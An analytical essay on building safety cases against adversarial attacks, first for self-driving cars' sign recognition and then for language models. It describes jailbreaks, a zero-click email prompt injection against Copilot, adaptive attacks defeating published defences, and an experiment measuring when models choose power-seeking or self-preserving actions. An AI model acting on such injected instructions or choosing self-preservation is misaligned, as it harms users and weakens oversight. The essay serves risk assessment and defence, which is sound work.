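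There is little data on how often attacks occur. Neither Breier and Hou nor Pavlitska and colleagues give a rate for real attacks on cars' perception systems. Breier and Hou analyse ten published attacks on vehicle components, seven of which used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism. These were demonstrations by researchers, so they show which paths work, not how often criminals use them. In December 2015, an attack on Ukraine's power grid cut off 80,000 customers. Netkachova and Bloomfield, in *Security Informed Safety*, describe it as the third publicly known targeted intrusion to cause outages or physical damage. That count covers industrial systems in general, and none of the three cases involved an adversarial example.

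When $P(\text{attack})$ is unknown, the formula can run backwards. Suppose attacks on Stop signs may cause at most one crash in 100 million hours of driving. With the figures above, each attack leads to a crash with probability $0.85 \times 0.01 = 0.0085$, so the tolerable rate of attacks is

$$\frac{10^{-8}}{0.0085} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per hour},$$

or one attack in about 850,000 hours. At ten signs an hour, no more than one encounter in 8.5 million may be with a stickered sign. The operator can't prove that attacks will stay below this limit, but can look for stickers in the fleet's recordings and act if they become too common. The limit is a condition of the safety claim, and somebody has to monitor it for as long as the cars are on the road.

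### One safety case or two?

Developers can account for attacks on a system in one of two ways. They can write separate safety and security cases and link them through stated assumptions. For example, the safety case might assume that nobody has tampered with the car's software, and the security case would then have to justify this. Or they can keep a single safety case and ask how an attack could undermine each of its claims. Netkachova and Bloomfield call this *security-informed safety*. They consider a safety case incomplete and unconvincing if it ignores security, and they found that a significant portion of the case has to change when security is included.

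The table applies their approach to the Stop-sign classifier.

| Claim in the safety case | How an attack could undermine it | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier misreads fewer than one sign in 10,000 | Stickers become common after the tests | Adaptive attacks by testers, and monitoring for stickers |
| The camera and the digital map rarely fail together | One attacker alters both | A test attack on both at once |
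| The network in the car is the one that the engineers tested | Somebody replaces it through a false update | Checks on the origin of every update |
| The failure rate will hold for the car's lifetime | Somebody publishes a better attack | Repeated testing with new attacks |

Some conflicts between safety and security appear only when the same people consider both. Many safety systems shut down when something is wrong, which usually prevents accidents. But if a car stops whenever its camera detects something suspicious, anyone can block a road with a few stickers. Netkachova and Bloomfield therefore want developers to plan for recovery as well as a safe stop.

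They also propose that developers define the attacks a system must withstand, including the attackers' capability and the frequency of attacks, and justify why this list represents the real threats. Attackers' claims need the same scrutiny. In 2013 a speaker at a security conference used a flight simulator to argue that an Android phone could hijack an airliner. According to Netkachova and Bloomfield, a proper analysis would have shown that the simulator did not realistically represent certified flight systems.

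Bloomfield and colleagues applied the approach to their experimental vehicle in 2019, using PAS 11281, a British code of practice on how security affects the safety of connected vehicles. The code covers company policy, development, design, the upkeep of defences and the handling of incidents. They recommended linking its clauses to the claims in the safety case. They expected industry to find the code challenging, especially when a company starts with a working prototype and adds security later, and they advised developers in that position to assess early whether adding it is feasible.

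Separate cases have practical advantages. Security experts may need to revise their work within days of a new attack, while safety experts prefer not to reopen an approved argument. Existing standards also encourage separation, since HARA and TARA come from different documents. Linked cases can work well for the car's software, because the carmaker controls the updates and can give evidence that nobody has tampered with them.

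Separate safety and security cases work less well for perception. A safety case that assumes unaltered road signs needs a security case to support that assumption, but the carmaker does not control the signs. Littlewood and colleagues argued in 1993 that a security assessment should draw the system boundary as widely as possible. For a car that reads signs, the boundary has to include the roadside. A single safety case makes it harder for the safety and security teams to each assume that the other is dealing with the signs.

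## Do these methods carry over to language models?

The statistical methods carry over better than the geometric ones. Researchers can estimate how often a language model gives harmful answers and extrapolate to much larger numbers of prompts, as long as users keep behaving as they did in the test. Attackers change their behaviour, so a safety argument also has to estimate how long they would need to defeat the safeguards and how much harm they would then do. Most inputs to that estimate are expert judgement. In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, mostly stated its conclusions about such risks in words such as "very low".

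### Text, answers and users

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random according to probabilities it computes. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add classifiers that block harmful prompts and answers. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets past these safeguards. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for another person.

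Text has no natural equivalent of the small ball around a photograph in which every image has the same true label. Adding two letters to "How do I lock this file?" gives "How do I unlock this file?", which needs a different answer. A paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning, so a proof that a model refuses every prompt within two letters of a dangerous one would not cover paraphrases. Jailbreakers also have no reason to stay close to any original prompt, since they can submit anything that works, like the spammers in Gilmer and colleagues' list.

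A prompt to a language model can have many correct answers, and the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, argue that a yes-or-no measure of success suits image classifiers, which give one prediction per input, but misses much of what a language model might have written. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) compared open models that all had an attack success rate of 0% on a standard set of prompts when they always chose the most likely next token. The models differed by two orders of magnitude on a measure of how easily their answers could still turn harmful.

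A difference in failure rates matters when models receive many prompts. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 dangerous prompts and another to 1 in 100,000. A test with 100 prompts would probably find no failure in either. After 10,000 prompts, the first model is almost certain to have failed at least once, while the second has about a 10% chance of having failed.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure. When a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release in June 2026, Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Whether a request is harmful can depend on who is asking. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous biology tasks look like ordinary research.

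The operational profile changes most. Hardly any Stop signs carry adversarial stickers, but a public chatbot's ordinary users include people who want to misuse it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, covering seven areas of harm. So usage records contain some real attacks, which a car's recordings normally don't, but attackers will change their prompts when the safeguards change.

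An attacker does not have to be a user of the model. In their 2026 survey of AI agents, Qi and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose private data without the victim clicking on anything. If a model can run programs or send messages, such an attack can lead to harmful actions as well as harmful text.

### Forecasting the worst of a million prompts

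Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. They define a prompt's *elicitation probability* $p$ as the chance that the model's answer to it shows a particular harmful behaviour. The average of $p$ over the operational profile is the probability of failure on demand (pfd). Over $n$ prompts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

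$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i).$$

A small test can badly underestimate the average because a few prompts may account for most of it. If one prompt in 10,000 has a $p$ of 0.5 and the rest have a $p$ of 0, a test of 1,000 prompts will miss every dangerous prompt 90% of the time. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate how the highest values of $p$ grow as the number of prompts increases.

They convert each $p$ into a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the *Gumbel* shape, in which the share of prompts above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises. If $S(\psi)$ is that share, then

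$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \quad a < 0.$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the point where $S = 1/n$. Converting the score back gives $p_n$, the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds:

$$-\ln p_n = c\, n^{-\beta},$$

where $c$ and $\beta$ are positive constants that follow from $a$ and $b$. Each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $\ln p_n$ by the same factor. Suppose that in a test one prompt in 100 has a $p$ above $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 has a $p$ above $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. The forecast is then $10^{-4.5}$ for one prompt in 10,000, about $10^{-3.4}$ for one in 100,000, and about $10^{-2.5}$, or 0.003, for one in a million.

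To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts asking about each of 19 dangerous substances. They measured the probability that several Claude models would give one fixed harmful answer, or a key word in it. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results for much larger sets. The alternative method in the table assumes that all the prompts' scores follow a normal distribution, instead of fitting only the highest scores.

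| Forecast | Typical error, Gumbel method | Typical error, normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest $p$ among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of prompts with $p$ above a threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test prompts | 20-fold | 300-fold |

(The paper gives average errors in powers of ten, such as 1.7 for the 50-fold error.)

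A 50-fold error is large for a safety argument, because each safety integrity level covers only a tenfold range. The forecast of the highest $p$ was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, so it can't serve as an upper bound without a safety margin. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty ranges for their forecasts to later work.

A smaller but more realistic test used Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer containing the key information as harmful. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of its attempts. Another experiment, with no attackers, used ordinary instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, followed by multiple-choice questions, to see which instructions made the model choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. Forecasts of the highest probability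 of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the alternative method.

These forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would require extrapolating by a factor of a million, and the straight line might not continue that far.

### When users adapt

Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the real prompts come from the same distribution. They tested only attackers who don't adapt, and they leave changes in the distribution to later research.

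The simplest adaptation is to repeat a promising prompt. In the example above, one prompt in a million has a $p$ of at least 0.003. An attacker who finds such a prompt and submits it 1,000 times has about a 95% chance of getting a harmful answer. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes a way to predict the risk from many such attempts by measuring a few. This doesn't help with attackers who invent something new.

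New methods change the forecast much more. If somebody finds a prompt with a $p$ of 0.5 and posts it online, ten people who each try it once have a 99.9% chance of at least one success between them. As with a newly published sticker pattern, a developer can't detect this change from the old tests. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probabilities while the model is in use, which would let the developer update the forecast after such a change.

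Many researchers test defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with a fixed collection of old attacks, or with automated attacks that they haven't adjusted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead designed attacks for each of 12 published defences, using several automated search methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, whereas the original evaluations had reported rates near zero for most of them.

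The result repeats the history of image defences, except that people found attacks the automated search missed. Simple programs are better than people at finding attacks on images, but on a selected set of text defences and tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A purely automated test can therefore miss weaknesses that are easy to exploit.

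"Collectively" means that at least one participant succeeded in each case, not that a typical user would. But for a model with millions of users, the best attacker can matter more than the typical one, because one person can publish a working method for everyone else.

Nasr and colleagues repeat the 2019 guidelines' warning that failed attacks don't prove that a defence is robust. They deliberately gave attackers ample computing power and did not study how hard each defence was to break. A defence that eventually fails might still delay an attacker for an hour or a year, and a safety argument needs an estimate of that delay.

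### From testers' hours to expected harm

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) base their argument on this delay. They imagine a developer whose model, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that with safeguards, the expected harm, measured for example in deaths per year, is below a threshold. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so the argument doesn't cover governments or expert teams.

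First, experts write a set of harmful requests representing what such a person would ask. Paid testers then try to get useful answers to them from the protected model. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives, and records how many requests each tester has fulfilled as the hours pass. If a tester would have lost their account, the developer adds the time it takes to get a new one, estimated in a separate test. The developer then combines and extrapolates the testers' curves to get $E(r)$, the time needed to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests. $E(r)$ is a practical version of the effort that Littlewood and colleagues wanted to measure in 1993.

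An *uplift model* converts this time into risk. Let $a$ be the number of attempts to cause harm each year, $D$ the average damage per success, $f_T(t)$ the distribution of the time that people will invest, and $p(t)$ the chance that an attempt succeeds within time $t$. The risk is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt.$$

The developer calculates $R$ twice, once for a world without the model and once for a world with the protected model, and the difference is the risk that the model adds. (The paper's formula for a world without the model contains the success curve for the unprotected model, evidently a misprint.)

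The testers' results enter through the success curve. If a novice would make $Q$ requests per week to an unprotected model, $r$ requests take $r/Q$ weeks. With safeguards, the same progress takes longer:

$$p_{\text{protected}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{unprotected}}(r/Q).$$

Suppose evading the safeguards adds one week to every week of assisted work. Someone using the protected model then needs twenty weeks to do what would take ten with the unprotected one. The table gives invented success rates for people who give up after different lengths of time.

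| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success without the model | With the unprotected model | With the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20 weeks | 40% | 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| 40 weeks | 10% | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| Average | | 0.14% | 3.5% | 0.95% |

With ten attempts a year, the expected number of successes is 0.014 without the model, 0.35 with the unprotected model and 0.095 with the protected one. The safeguards therefore reduce the added risk from 0.336 successes a year to 0.081, or by about three quarters. If evasion added three weeks instead of one, the average success rate with the protected model would fall to 0.14%, the same as without the model, so the model would add no risk.

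*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) instead measures effort as the computation an automated attack needs before the risk reaches 50%. It found that one version of a model needed about 11 trillion more operations than others with similar attack success rates. Such measurements are cheaper to repeat than tests with people, but they don't show how long a human attacker would take.

### How much of the estimate is judgement?

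Only one of the seven inputs to the uplift model comes mainly from testing the safeguards.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Damage per success | Expert judgement |
| Time that people will invest | Expert judgement |
| Success rate without the model | Expert judgement |
| Success rate with the unprotected model | Experts, using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities |
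| Requests per week | Experts, using the same tests |
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Testers, with expert adjustments for illegal methods that testers can't try |

The number of attempts is the same unknown as $P(\text{attack})$ for road signs, and the estimated risk is proportional to it.

The model also depends on six assumptions, including that the number of attempts is fixed, attempts are independent, the language model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, and people make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues accept that some are false but say that a developer can make all six conservative. Independence looks especially doubtful, because one published jailbreak can help many people at once.

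Clymer and colleagues deal with published jailbreaks mainly by planning a response. Testers keep looking for weaknesses after release, including by searching the internet and black markets as attackers would, and the developer must correct the problem within a month if the forecast risk approaches the threshold. In an example simulation, a jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless, but a month is fast enough because harmful projects take time and the risk crosses the threshold only after three months. A month would be too slow for harm that somebody could cause within days, and they do not resolve that case.

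This plan addresses the problem Nasr and colleagues raise better than a single test before release would, because it doesn't rely on the safeguards holding. It does rely on the developer hearing about a serious jailbreak soon after attackers do. The written safety case supports several claims only with the phrase "expert assessment", including the claims that the requests are representative, that the six assumptions are conservative, and that the experts' own estimates are conservative. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally more helpful than no model.

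### Developers' risk reports in 2026

Developers can argue that a model is too weak to help with serious harm, or that safeguards control what it can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes both kinds of safety case and aims to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". The first kind stops working as models become more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two forms of one model. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

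Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the contribution of the company's models to catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", drawing on evidence from attacks. Some of this evidence comes from a programme that pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new *universal* jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. Since May 2025, an average of more than 100 hackers a month had tried to obtain answers to eight test questions. The company knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak against its classifiers in that time. However, its hackers and other testers had found some privately, and fixing these took longer than the company had hoped.

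The closest thing to a probability in this argument is an expectation, repeated from an earlier analysis, that highly effective public jailbreaks will be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". This estimates how often the safeguards will be open to a known attack, not how often anyone will cause harm. It is reassuring only if a harmful project needs the model's help for weeks or months, which Anthropic expects but admits is uncertain. If one day's help were enough, an attacker could wait until a jailbreak was available.

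The report also describes a two-day trial in which people planned the acquisition of a biological weapon. Those with an unprotected Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, and those with only the internet scored 25%. The first score is 2.53 times the second, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. These scores are marks for written plans, all of which contained critical failures, so they are not the success rates that the uplift model needs. Anthropic says that such results are hard to translate into how much the model would help in a real project lasting months.

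There is also little information about the number of attempts. The company had planned to search past conversations for jailbreaks, which could have shown how often people found them, but made this a lower priority because the results had not been useful enough to act on.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 report that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The February rating appeared during that period. No jailbreak test would have found this failure, because engineers would have had to check whether the classifiers were running at all. Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes a claim that the safeguards tested represent those in use, and a test of the public product could not have supported that claim for the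 contractors' version.

Some of the 2026 arguments claim that a system is no worse than an existing one. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often argue this way because no fixed standard of correct behaviour is available. For example, the July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had rated "very low". Any error in that rating would carry over to the assessment of the new model.

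Anthropic has also published an early draft of a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Like the feasibility ratings for attacks on cars, it can help a developer decide what to fix first. However, it does not include the number of attempts or the chance that one succeeds, so a developer cannot use it to convert a rating of "very low" into an expected number of harmful events per year.
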